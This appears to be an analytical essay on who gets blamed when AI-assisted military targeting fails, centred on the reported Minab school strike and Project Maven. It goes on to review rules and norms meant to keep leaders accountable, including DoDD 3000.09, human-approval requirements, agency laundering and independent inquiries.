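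The investigators had considered whether AI was at fault. Officials told the paper that the mistake was probably a common human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Asked about the article, Trump said, "I don't know about that."

A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, went further and blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the images, or just an internet search, would have revealed the school.

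An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Nobody had connected the tool to the official target database, a system from the 1980s that still depends largely on people typing in updates and whose replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its entry in the database.

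Good evidence supports the data explanation, and military databases were failing in this way long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had relied on old maps and thought the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered as his workforce was "spread thin". The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

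But people decide how often to update a database, how many staff to employ for the job and whether to check the entries before a war. "Outdated data" can therefore mean that a junior analyst was careless, that several administrations neglected the database's funding, or that a commander skipped a check. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the original Maven project, took the last view, telling the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

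### "Humans will always make final decisions"

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, released a video on 11 March, the same day as the New York Times report. In it he praised "advanced AI tools" that sorted through large amounts of data in seconds, but added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify the systems, and his command declined to discuss the school. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April he repeated that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

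Cooper was describing how his command worked in general, and he may have believed what he said. Still, his statement limits what he can say about Minab later. By promising that people make every decision, he gave the public a reason to hold people, rather than AI, responsible when a decision turns out badly.

Officials have a strong reason to promise human control anyway. Jungherr and colleagues found that people in nine countries disliked military AI most when it acted without human intervention, so a government that wants support for such systems will stress that humans control them. That makes it hard to blame the AI for a mistake, because the government would then need to play down human control. Reassurance comes first, since the government has to defend the system every day and needs an excuse only after a failure.

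Cooper came closest to accepting responsibility at a congressional hearing on 19 May, when he said that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that he also said the investigation was "coming to an end", while a lawmaker complained of "endless stalling".

### What the Pentagon's review reportedly found

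The findings had reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official told CNN that the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved many possible missteps. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, also citing CNN, reported that a review of the intelligence was delayed too. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

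In September Bloomberg published an account of the unreleased review. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) lists the causes as outdated intelligence, satellite images that had not been updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that people involved in the review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended attacking the school on the first day, because military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

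This partly contradicts officials' view in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. The two accounts could both be true if a person failed to update the record, Maven turned the record into a recommendation, and people who trusted the recommendation didn't check the record. Maven also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for anyone to question the targets.

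The reported failing is automation bias. Bloomberg's sources described staff who believed the system too readily, and nothing in the summaries suggests that they approved targets they doubted because Maven would protect them. The sources blamed the people who had used Maven more than Maven itself. Müller and colleagues expected people to blame this kind of "user error".

Nobody outside the government can check the account, because the Pentagon has not released the review. Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth on 13 October to ask for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased.

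The delay looks more like blame avoidance than anything officials said about AI does. Weaver would call it limiting the agenda, since an unpublished report is hard to debate in a campaign. The CNN official's explanation could also be true, since failures going back years would take time to trace. But in 2021, after a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The general in charge said he was fully responsible. The Pentagon then punished nobody, so the people involved suffered little for admitting the mistake.

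### The companies and the UN

Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to The Washington Post in March. Palantir later said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

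The companies and the admiral therefore gave nearly the same answer for different reasons. If humans decide, the military can defend its use of AI and the vendor can defend its product. Amodei's uncertainty may well be real, since a company may not see what a customer does on classified networks. But because of that uncertainty, the firm best able to explain the model cannot tell the public what it did.

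Anthropic had been more willing to bring up the war in court. On 9 March it sued the administration, which had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Its lawyers cited press reports that the department had used Anthropic's tools to attack Iran within hours of acting against the company, presumably to show that the government did not really think the tools were dangerous. The lawyers made no claim about the school, which shows that a supplier can benefit from its part in a campaign without commenting on a particular strike.

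The most severe judgement came from a UN fact-finding mission in September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two airstrikes, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). One of the strikes hit a sports centre in the town of Lamerd. The investigators said that US forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

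News reports quote the mission's legal wording differently. EconoTimes gives the crime as making a civilian object the object of an attack, while Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes a passage about "launching an indiscriminate attack". Anzalone also reports that the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base next door had hit the school by accident. That fits the American officials' account that the building was on the target list. But aiming at the building does not show that the targeters knew it was a school, and the officials have said that they did not know.

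A finding of recklessness weakens the excuse that the data was old. If the offence is attacking without checking properly, then saying "our records were out of date" or "the system recommended it" comes close to admitting it. Investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

### Who blamed whom

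| Who | Whom or what they blamed | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, March | Iran | Escaping blame for children killed on the first day of a war he had ordered |
| Officials who spoke to the New York Times, March | Old data and human error | Protection for the military's AI programme, and blame spread over several agencies |
| Albergotti's sources, March | Human analysts | A stronger case for using more AI |
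| Critics of military AI | AI, or too much reliance on it | Support for limits on such systems |
| Former Pentagon staff | Hegseth's staff cuts | Vindication of the offices he had cut |
| Bloomberg's sources, September | Old intelligence, staff cuts and users who trusted Maven too much | Unclear, since they are anonymous |
| Palantir | Nobody by name, but not its software | Its reputation and its military contracts |
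| Iran | The United States, and at first Israel too | Sympathy abroad and support at home |
| UN mission | US forces | Little that is obvious, apart from showing that its work matters |

An accusation can be true even when the accuser gains from it. Iran used the children's deaths as propaganda, but the American military probably did kill them. The officials who blamed old data had an AI programme to protect, but strong evidence supports their explanation.

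No senior official appears to have publicly used AI as an excuse for the Minab strike. Trump blamed an adversary, anonymous officials blamed databases and analysts, and the one commander who discussed AI in public said that humans decide. Critics of the government were the most eager to blame AI, and they wanted to increase the blame on leaders for having used it. Iran's ambassador to the UN was still condemning the "weaponization of AI" on 24 November.

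This fits poorly with the theory that leaders will use AI as a scapegoat, but these leaders may have had several reasons not to. Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" strategy in January, so blaming Maven would have meant blaming his own policy. Old databases were easier to blame because several governments had neglected them. Officials may also have suspected that following an algorithm would not reduce the blame, as Ozer and colleagues found for judges. And because the findings are still secret, officials have not yet needed to give a full explanation. A published report could change this, particularly if it repeats the charge that staff trusted Maven too much.

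### Did anyone adopt Maven for cover?

Even if an official had blamed Maven, that would not prove that anyone had bought it to avoid blame, as the case of Iraq showed.

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Officials have justified expanding it by saying that it is fast and replaces eight or nine separate systems with one, though they may have had other, undisclosed reasons. None of these accounts contains a memo, a witness or a procurement decision that suggests anyone wanted the system as protection from blame. There is also no sign that commanders relied on it more when they expected an inquiry, or that they knowingly accepted worse advice because it would be easier to defend. Such evidence would be secret if it existed, so its absence from newspapers doesn't prove much.

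The clearest allegation of cover in these reports concerns an office staffed by people rather than an AI system. Congress directed the Pentagon to set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to reduce civilian deaths. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Wes Bryant, whom the Pentagon forced out of a senior post there, said that Hegseth's team had kept what was left of the center mostly so that the team could say it was following the law. A serving official replied "Yup. No notes" when asked about Bryant's view that the mission was now a shell for legal self-protection.

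Bryant has a grievance, and the anonymous official may too, but they are describing an attempt to avoid blame in advance, which Hinterleitner and Sager associate with the fox. An office with nine people costs little and lets a minister say that he has experts on civilian harm. It may even protect him from blame better than an AI would, because people expect experts to care.

### Fewer people and more AI checks

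Cooper said that Central Command's own civilian-harm team had also been cut, from ten people to one. In May the Pentagon's inspector general described the department's civilian-protection work as largely "inactive". The department also abandoned a database for tracking harm to civilians. Cooper said in May that he had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. He knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after his forces had used 13,629 munitions.

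It is unclear whether the cuts led to the bombing in Minab. They stopped the centre's work on updating the "no-strike lists" of protected sites such as schools, and one former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was the natural result of the cuts. But Bryant said everyone knew the list was already out of date when he worked there, and the analyst's note had gone unseen since 2019. With 40 people, the centre might have found the school in time.

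The cuts also fit poorly with the idea that leaders feared blame for civilian deaths, since such leaders would want more people working to prevent those deaths. Perhaps Hegseth expected little blame for foreign victims, who cannot vote. If so, he would have had little need to shift blame onto an AI. Keeping fewer records of the dead also makes blame less likely, whether or not anyone intended that.

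The centre was developing an AI assistant while it was losing staff. The centre said the tool cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 per cent during an army exercise. A serving official told The Intercept that another tool, built with Maven, gave civilians a "better layer of protection". Neither claim shows whether the assessments were right.

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The system can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also added more public information and tightened its rules for refreshing old targets. These changes seem sensible, since the school was easy to find online. But Maven still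 cannot correct errors in the official databases, so a person has to do it.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the main risk is that no one checks the AI's answer afterwards. He warned that if AI merely copies what the military already does, it can speed up the same errors.

The new checks will also change who can blame whom next time. If Maven doesn't flag a building that turns out to be a school, the commander can say that he ran every available check and none of them found a problem. If Maven does flag it and he attacks anyway, investigators may find the warning in the system's records. He would therefore have good reason to hold back whenever Maven flagged a target, which could save lives, but less reason to look for himself when it didn't. Central Command has only one civilian-harm specialist left, so somebody else would have to look into most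 of the warnings.

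## Rules and norms that keep leaders answerable, 2012 to 2026

Maven's new checks may stop a commander from hitting a school, but they don't settle who is responsible if he does. The oldest rule for this is command responsibility, which war crimes courts developed after the Second World War for superiors who let their troops commit atrocities. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty of crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Prosecutors must show more against a civilian superior, such as a defence minister, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

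This rule can apply to senior leaders, but it requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, and software can't commit one. It also doesn't fit a leader who gives the order herself, so prosecutors would have to charge her directly. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025; "AWS" stands for autonomous weapon systems) explains that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require intent. A leader who bombs an airfield because she believes a false forecast has probably not committed such a crime.

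The crime of aggression fits a leader better, because only people who direct a state's political or military action can commit it. But she could plead that she sincerely believed an attack was coming. The International Criminal Court also cannot try nationals of states outside its treaty for this crime, including those of the United States, China, Russia and Israel, unless the UN Security Council refers the case. When Bo wrote, nobody had prosecuted anyone for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

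### The Pentagon's directive

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive aimed to make failures leading to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The department revised the directive in January 2023, but *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official announcement, described its core as unchanged.

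Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, people who authorise, direct or operate weapons with autonomous functions must do so with appropriate care and within the law. The word "authorise" could cover a general or even a defence secretary. The directive does not cover a leader who relies on an AI's forecast, because it excludes systems that only advise. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive also sets no specific rules for using and testing AI.

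The directive's most demanding safeguard is a review by senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. Two of the officials are the same at both stages. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need".

The Pentagon has made little use of this review. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that, before the 2023 revision, no part of the department had ever triggered it. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had studied opinion on autonomous weapons and by then worked at the Pentagon, confirmed this. The review does not apply to laboratory work, prototypes and field experiments, and Breaking Defense placed even the most advanced programmes in those categories.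 DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would still not discuss its reviews nine months after the revision. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a weapon has passed a review, avoided one or received a waiver.

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also asked how the new version would guard against bad targeting recommendations from AI advisers, a subject the old version had left out. In July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still complaining that nobody could agree on what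 an autonomous weapon is. It is not clear that the Pentagon met its 3 September deadline.

### Promises of human control

Governments have made several broader promises about military AI. They differ in whom they make answerable.

| Text | What it promises | Does it name the leader who chose to rely on the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles of responsible use, 2021 | "Clear human responsibility" for AI applications | No, any human will do |
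| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | A responsible human chain of command, and senior officials who oversee high-consequence uses | Partly, since it names senior officials as overseers |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Faster adoption, with one accountable leader for each priority project | Only as the person who has to deliver the project |
| White House memorandum, June 2026 | Commanders and agency heads who answer for free speech, privacy and surveillance | Yes, but not for mistaken attacks |
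| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI, by the American account | No |

More than 50 states have endorsed the US-led 2023 declaration on military AI, but it is not binding and gives victims and voters no basis for going to court. An early version promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing" as well as carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons. That promise would have covered AI advisers, but the drafters had removed it by November 2023.

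The Biden administration put similar wording into a framework for its agencies in 2024. Trump's memorandum rescinded the framework's parent document "and associated guidance". It also provides for a classified annex, which may contain something like the old rule. In December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. That principle covers how a decision is carried out more than what persuaded the president to make it.

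The January strategy, by contrast, removes a restraint that came from outside the government. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Hegseth's department decided to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The change may also make responsibility clearer, since a minister who has insisted on choosing every use can hardly blame the supplier afterwards for allowing it.

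The latest promise, and the hardest to verify, came after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks.

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to Congress's annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" has the same weakness as NATO's, because it does not specify which human is responsible.

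A head of government with an AI adviser can very easily keep most of these promises, because she is a human and makes the decision herself. She would keep them even if she read only the first line of a warning before ordering a strike, since a human would still have been in control throughout.

### The person who approves

Rules that require a human to approve an AI's output can fail because people do the job badly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted only decisions that a machine makes alone, so an agency could satisfy them by having someone click a button to approve each decision.

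The stricter policies require an overseer who understands the algorithm, can override it and does not rely on it too much. Green found little evidence that such oversight works. People who are free to override algorithms usually override them in the wrong cases, and explanations can increase their trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

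Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, police forces and laboratory studies, and soldiers may be better at judging when to override advice. The West Point cadets rarely followed bad advice, but they often rejected correct advice, which fits the finding that people are poor judges of when to override it.

Green's other criticism, which is more relevant to blame, is that a human-approval rule draws attention to the employee who approved the algorithm's output. The agency's leaders decide whether to buy the algorithm, how to set it up and how much time staff have to check it. Under such a rule, the agency can praise the algorithm when it works and blame the employee when it doesn't.

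Detroit police arrested a man based on a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. So did the police chief, who said on television that facial recognition had not failed and that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers had been careless, but the chief's department had given them a tool with that record.

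The two officers had become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Her research on aviation found that as automated systems took over more of the flying, responsibility for accidents stayed with the pilot. In a later case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the operator had been watching a programme on her phone. They also found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove, and had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

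When a leader receives the AI's advice directly, no other human stands between her and the system to act as a crumple zone and absorb the blame. If an analyst has to approve every warning before it reaches her, the blame can fall on the analyst instead. Filler calls human-approval requirements meaningless when the approver only follows a procedure and no longer exercises judgement. He notes that senior leaders can then claim they lacked knowledge or control, which pushes accountability down the ranks.

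### When citing the system is an evasion

Forbidding leaders to mention the AI at all would be unreasonable, because parliament needs to know if a forecast influenced the decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, offer a way to tell an honest explanation from an evasive one. They compare the evasive kind to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with a legal business's takings to hide where it came from.

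Their main example is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it but fears the anger of the people who teach it. She therefore hands the question to a committee whose members, as she knows, want to abolish it too, and afterwards tells the angry teachers that the committee decided. In their definition, a person launders her agency when:

1. she is morally responsible for some matter;
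2. she makes sure that another person, body or process is partly the cause of what happens;
3. she presents that other party as neutral, reliable or the like;
4. this hides how far she caused the result herself; and
5. she therefore fails to account properly for something she is responsible for.

The last condition matters most. Suppose another department head also expects her committee to abolish the subject, but appoints it because she believes that departments should govern themselves. Her part in the result may be just as hard to see. But when her colleagues ask why she set up the committee, she can truthfully give that reason, and she owes them no other explanation.

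Suppose two prime ministers each order a strike after an AI system estimates a 90 per cent chance of invasion. The first had told her officials to adjust the system until it gave warnings about a neighbour she already wanted to attack, and she tells parliament that an impartial system detected the threat. The second left the settings to the people who tested the system, and she tells parliament what the tests showed and why she thought 90 per cent was enough. If no invasion was coming, both are responsible for the deaths, but only the first has laundered her agency by presenting her own choice as the system's finding.

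A committee can ask whether the reference to the AI helps to explain the leader's decision or merely ends the questioning. But both prime ministers may use the same words, so to tell them apart the committee needs the AI's settings and test results, and the instructions that officials received. A government can classify all of these. The committee's test also clears a leader who sincerely trusted a bad system. That seems right because she hid nothing, but she still made a mistake, so passing the test should not be enough to keep her in office.

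### Answering as if she had decided

Under a more direct norm, a leader who delegates a decision to AI would answer for the result as if she had decided herself. The US Navy applies the same rule to its captains. In most countries no court could enforce the norm against a head of government, so parliament, her party and the voters would have to.

The earlier model shows why the norm is attractive. In that model, the leader accepts a system less accurate than herself when she is blamed less for its mistakes than for her own, and refuses a more accurate system when she is blamed more for its mistakes. If the blame is the same, she delegates only when the system is more accurate than she is. The norm therefore rules out both extra blame and reduced blame for using a machine.

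Britain already has a similar convention that ministers answer for their departments. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned within days, although his officials had misread the danger too. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, stayed and won the next election. The convention made somebody senior answer for the failure, but it also drew blame away from her.

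A leader can evade the norm by denying that she delegated anything, which is easy if secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing how a strike came about. She can also have a junior minister adopt the system, or say that her predecessor adopted it. Having each new government confirm or cancel the automatic systems it inherits would partly address that last excuse, because someone in office would always have chosen them.

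A leader can accept responsibility in words without doing anything more. She may even benefit, since Miller and Reeves found that executives who accept blame keep more support than those who deflect it. For the norm to keep her answerable, she must also explain her reasons to people who can reject them and act on that judgment.

### Reasons for following as well as overriding

Some agencies require staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before overriding an algorithm. Green mentions this as a safeguard that deserves testing. It may well prevent careless overrides, but if nobody has to justify following the algorithm, following it is less work and leaves less for critics to find. In the model, the rule raises the expected blame for overriding (O) without changing the expected blame for following (F).

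An equal norm would require officials to give a reason in both cases. An inspector general or audit office could enforce it by checking a sample of decisions, including ones that turned out well. Otherwise people will examine only the failures, and officials will learn which kind of failure gets them into trouble.

Equal treatment would remove the distortion that the AI adds to a leader's choice between striking and waiting. She would strike if she thought the chance of an attack was above 33 per cent, whatever the AI had forecast. Without equal treatment, her threshold is 27 per cent after a warning and 56 per cent after a forecast of no attack. The 33 per cent threshold is still below 50 because she fears a missed attack more than a mistaken strike, which no rule about AI will change.

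A large headquarters could spare the staff to write down reasons for each target, although the usual complaint is that this takes too long. At 15 minutes each, reasons for the 1,000 or so targets struck on the first day of the Iran war would have taken 250 hours, or about 31 officers each working one eight-hour shift. It would be much harder for a crew with seconds to decide, who would need to rely on reasons that somebody gave when authorising the system.

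Officials can also evade the norm by pasting in the same sentence every time, or by letting the AI write the reasons. Unless the software records every run, an office that wants support for a decision can run the system several times and file only the forecast that supports it. It would help to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, a technique Green describes. Experiments suggest that this improves their use of the advice, and it would also leave evidence of motive. If a minister first put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent and then struck after a warning, an inquiry could ask her what in the warning had changed her mind.

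### A name before deployment

The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high standing should accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They called this "blank check" responsibility. They were replying to Robert Sparrow, who had given the example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They argued that people can agree to take responsibility even for events they do not cause, as a condition of holding a prestigious office.

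One objection is that requiring a signature only gives people someone to blame, while the leader who wanted the weapon avoids blame. If Sparrow is right that the commander could not have prevented the massacre, punishing her is unfair even if she agreed to it in writing. A government might also look for a signatory who is close to retirement, much as companies hired the interim executives whom Bartling and Fischbacher noticed.

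The proposal is more convincing if the signature covers the signatory's decision that the system was good enough for a particular use, because she controlled that decision and could have refused. Filler argues that a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. On that view, a commander who later says she did not understand the system is admitting that she was wrong to delegate to it.

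Green's own proposal could supply the contents of the document. An agency would have to write a report justifying the use of an algorithm for a given decision at all, with evidence that people can oversee it. The agency would then have to publish the report and win approval before using the algorithm. Green would bar untrustworthy algorithms from decisions that need much discretion. That bar seems to cover a forecast meant to justify a war, since the decision involves far more than prediction and there are few past cases on which to test the algorithm.

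A legislature could enforce this by refusing to fund any system without a named sponsor. For secret systems, a committee with security clearance would have to stand in for the public. That is a weaker check because its members cannot tell voters what worried them. The Pentagon's directive shows that officials could also get around such a rule by keeping a system in its experimental phase or declaring an urgent need. Neither of the directive's lists of approving officials includes an elected politician. Having several officials approve a system together may improve the review, but it also lets each of them blame the others.

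Corporate law offers a rough precedent. Since 2002, chief executives of American listed companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under this law, denied knowing about a huge fraud at his company, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Personal certification makes it harder for executives to deny involvement, but they can still claim that nobody told them about the wrongdoing.

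A named sponsor might also refuse good systems. If she bears the blame for every failure and gets little credit for the lives a system saves, her safest choice is never to sign. One solution is to make her sign refusals too and give her reasons.

### Inquiries that someone else starts

Leaders who can decide whether to hold an inquiry will often decide against it, or choose its questions. Bush's commission on Iraq could examine the intelligence agencies but not how he used their work. A law could instead require an independent inquiry after certain events, such as a strike on an AI-recommended target that kills more than ten civilians, or an attack that an AI adviser failed to predict. Parliament or a court would appoint the members.

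In Hinterleitner and Sager's terms, such a law raises the chance that blame has consequences. A leader who expects strangers to read the records also has less reason to prepare an excuse, but she may prepare for the inquiry instead. If its members tend to ask why she ignored a warning, and rarely why she believed one, fear of them will push her towards following the AI.

An inquiry can place the blame on a leader's advisers, as Israel's Agranat Commission did after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973. In April 1974 it recommended removing the chief of staff and the head of military intelligence, who had misjudged the threat. It found no direct fault with Prime Minister Golda Meir or her defence minister, and left their political responsibility for others to judge. Many Israelis thought this unjust, and after public protests Meir resigned within days. If a leader relied on an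 AI adviser, a similar commission might blame the software and the officials who ran it, and voters would again have to decide whether to hold the leader responsible.

Governments can also delay an inquiry. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war lasted from 2009 to 2016, partly because of long arguments over whether it could publish Tony Blair's messages to George W. Bush. By the time it reported, Blair had been out of office for nine years. The unreleased findings on the Minab strike show that even a short delay helps a government if an election takes place before publication. Fixed deadlines would make delay harder, as would letting inquiry members see secret papers without asking each department for permission. Members of the inquiry into the Falklands invasion had such access, and it took about six months.

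American law keeps the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board out of suits for damages, so its investigators can concentrate on what caused a crash. An inquiry into an AI's false warning would probably learn more with similar protection, because programmers and analysts would have less to fear from talking. But such an inquiry would not make the leader answer to anyone. It may be best to protect junior witnesses and let a separate parliamentary hearing question the people who chose the system.

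### Judging how she decided

The Falklands inquiry reported in January 1983 that it could not justify blaming the government for the invasion. Carrington had left office nine months earlier. Voters and colleagues had judged him by the outcome before anyone had examined how he reached his decisions.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people reach their judgement than about a specific outcome.

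Some ways of holding people accountable can do harm. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who learn that they must answer to an audience only after committing themselves mostly look for arguments that they were right. A leader and her officials are in the second position when they face their first serious questions after a strike.

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick applied these ideas to automation in an experiment where students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer of the mistakes associated with automation bias. This is encouraging because it suggests that people who fear being questioned will not necessarily defer to a machine to avoid blame. But the students had no careers to protect, and nobody was going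 to publicly compare their decisions with the aid's advice.

Parliaments, courts martial and inquiries could apply a norm of judging leaders by how they decide. They could ask what a leader knew at the time, which alternatives she considered, whether she asked how often the AI's warnings had been wrong, and whether anyone argued against her. If she had followed a good process, she would be protected after an unlucky result and would have less need to blame the AI. A bad process would count against her even if a strike she ordered happened to stop an invasion.

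This norm may be the easiest to fake. A ministry can hold the meeting, record a dissent and attach the AI's report, then do what the minister already wanted. It can also cite the AI consultation as evidence that everyone was careful. The questions therefore have to be about what people did with the advice. Secrecy is also a problem, because an outside judge can't use minutes that only the government can see.

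There is also evidence that outcomes should continue to count. In 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy became more accurate than those held accountable only for their reasoning. Those held accountable for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and shared more useful knowledge than the accuracy group. But tournament forecasters make many predictions and soon learn which were wrong, whereas a leader may decide on a pre-emptive strike once in her career and never learn what would have happened otherwise. The outcome is then weaker evidence of her judgement, so a combined standard should probably give more weight to process.

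### Does war already have this gap?

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller doubted in 2023 that AI creates a special problem of accountability, an argument that Bo sets out and then answers. Heller argued that a soldier commits no crime if he attacks a civilian vehicle that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank, or if he fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills a family. Armies have always caused deaths for which the law punishes nobody. Heller thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they cause more such deaths, and he expects them to cause fewer because they should identify targets better than frightened or tired people do.

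Bo accepts that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable. Lawmakers chose to punish mainly intended harm, and governments have shown little will to investigate the rest. Bo cites the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can find a reason why the civilian deaths are not their fault. The planner says that the commander wanted a low casualty estimate, and the commander says that he relied on the estimate. If calling a strike a "mistake" already hides such failures, adding an AI gives everyone involved one more thing to blame.

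Bo also questions whether anyone can make Heller's comparison between human and machine errors. States have not agreed on how many errors an autonomous weapon may make, and because of secrecy, there are few statistics on human errors. Most systems now in use advise people, so many mistakes have both human and technical causes, and a count of "machine errors" would depend heavily on who did the counting.

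Even good figures could mislead if they covered only accuracy. Suppose people choose the wrong target in 20 strikes out of 100, and an AI helps them cut this to 10 out of 100. If the AI also lets the same staff plan 400 strikes, the number of wrong targets rises from 20 to 40. Heller could reply that some of those strikes would shorten the war, but this is an argument about whether to fight that way, and somebody in authority has to make and defend it.

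Heller's argument seems stronger under current criminal law. If the law already leaves honest mistakes unpunished, a leader who wants to avoid blame gains little legal protection by relying on an AI. The consequences she has to fear are mostly political, and whether she escapes them depends on whether parliaments and voters insist on an answer. Bo expects courts to pay more attention to foreseeable risks and failures of supervision. If they do, a leader who knew a system's error rate and used it anyway would face greater legal risk than before.

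### The cost of saying no

Almost everything described so far would make leaders more careful about using AI, but Filler warns that refusing to use it can also be wrong. If a tested system would probably spare civilians, a commander who keeps a slower human process that is worse at telling civilians from combatants, so that nobody can accuse her of trusting a machine, has accepted avoidable deaths to protect her conscience. Filler counts her among leaders with "dirty hands", a term from political philosophy for people who will do some harm whatever they choose.

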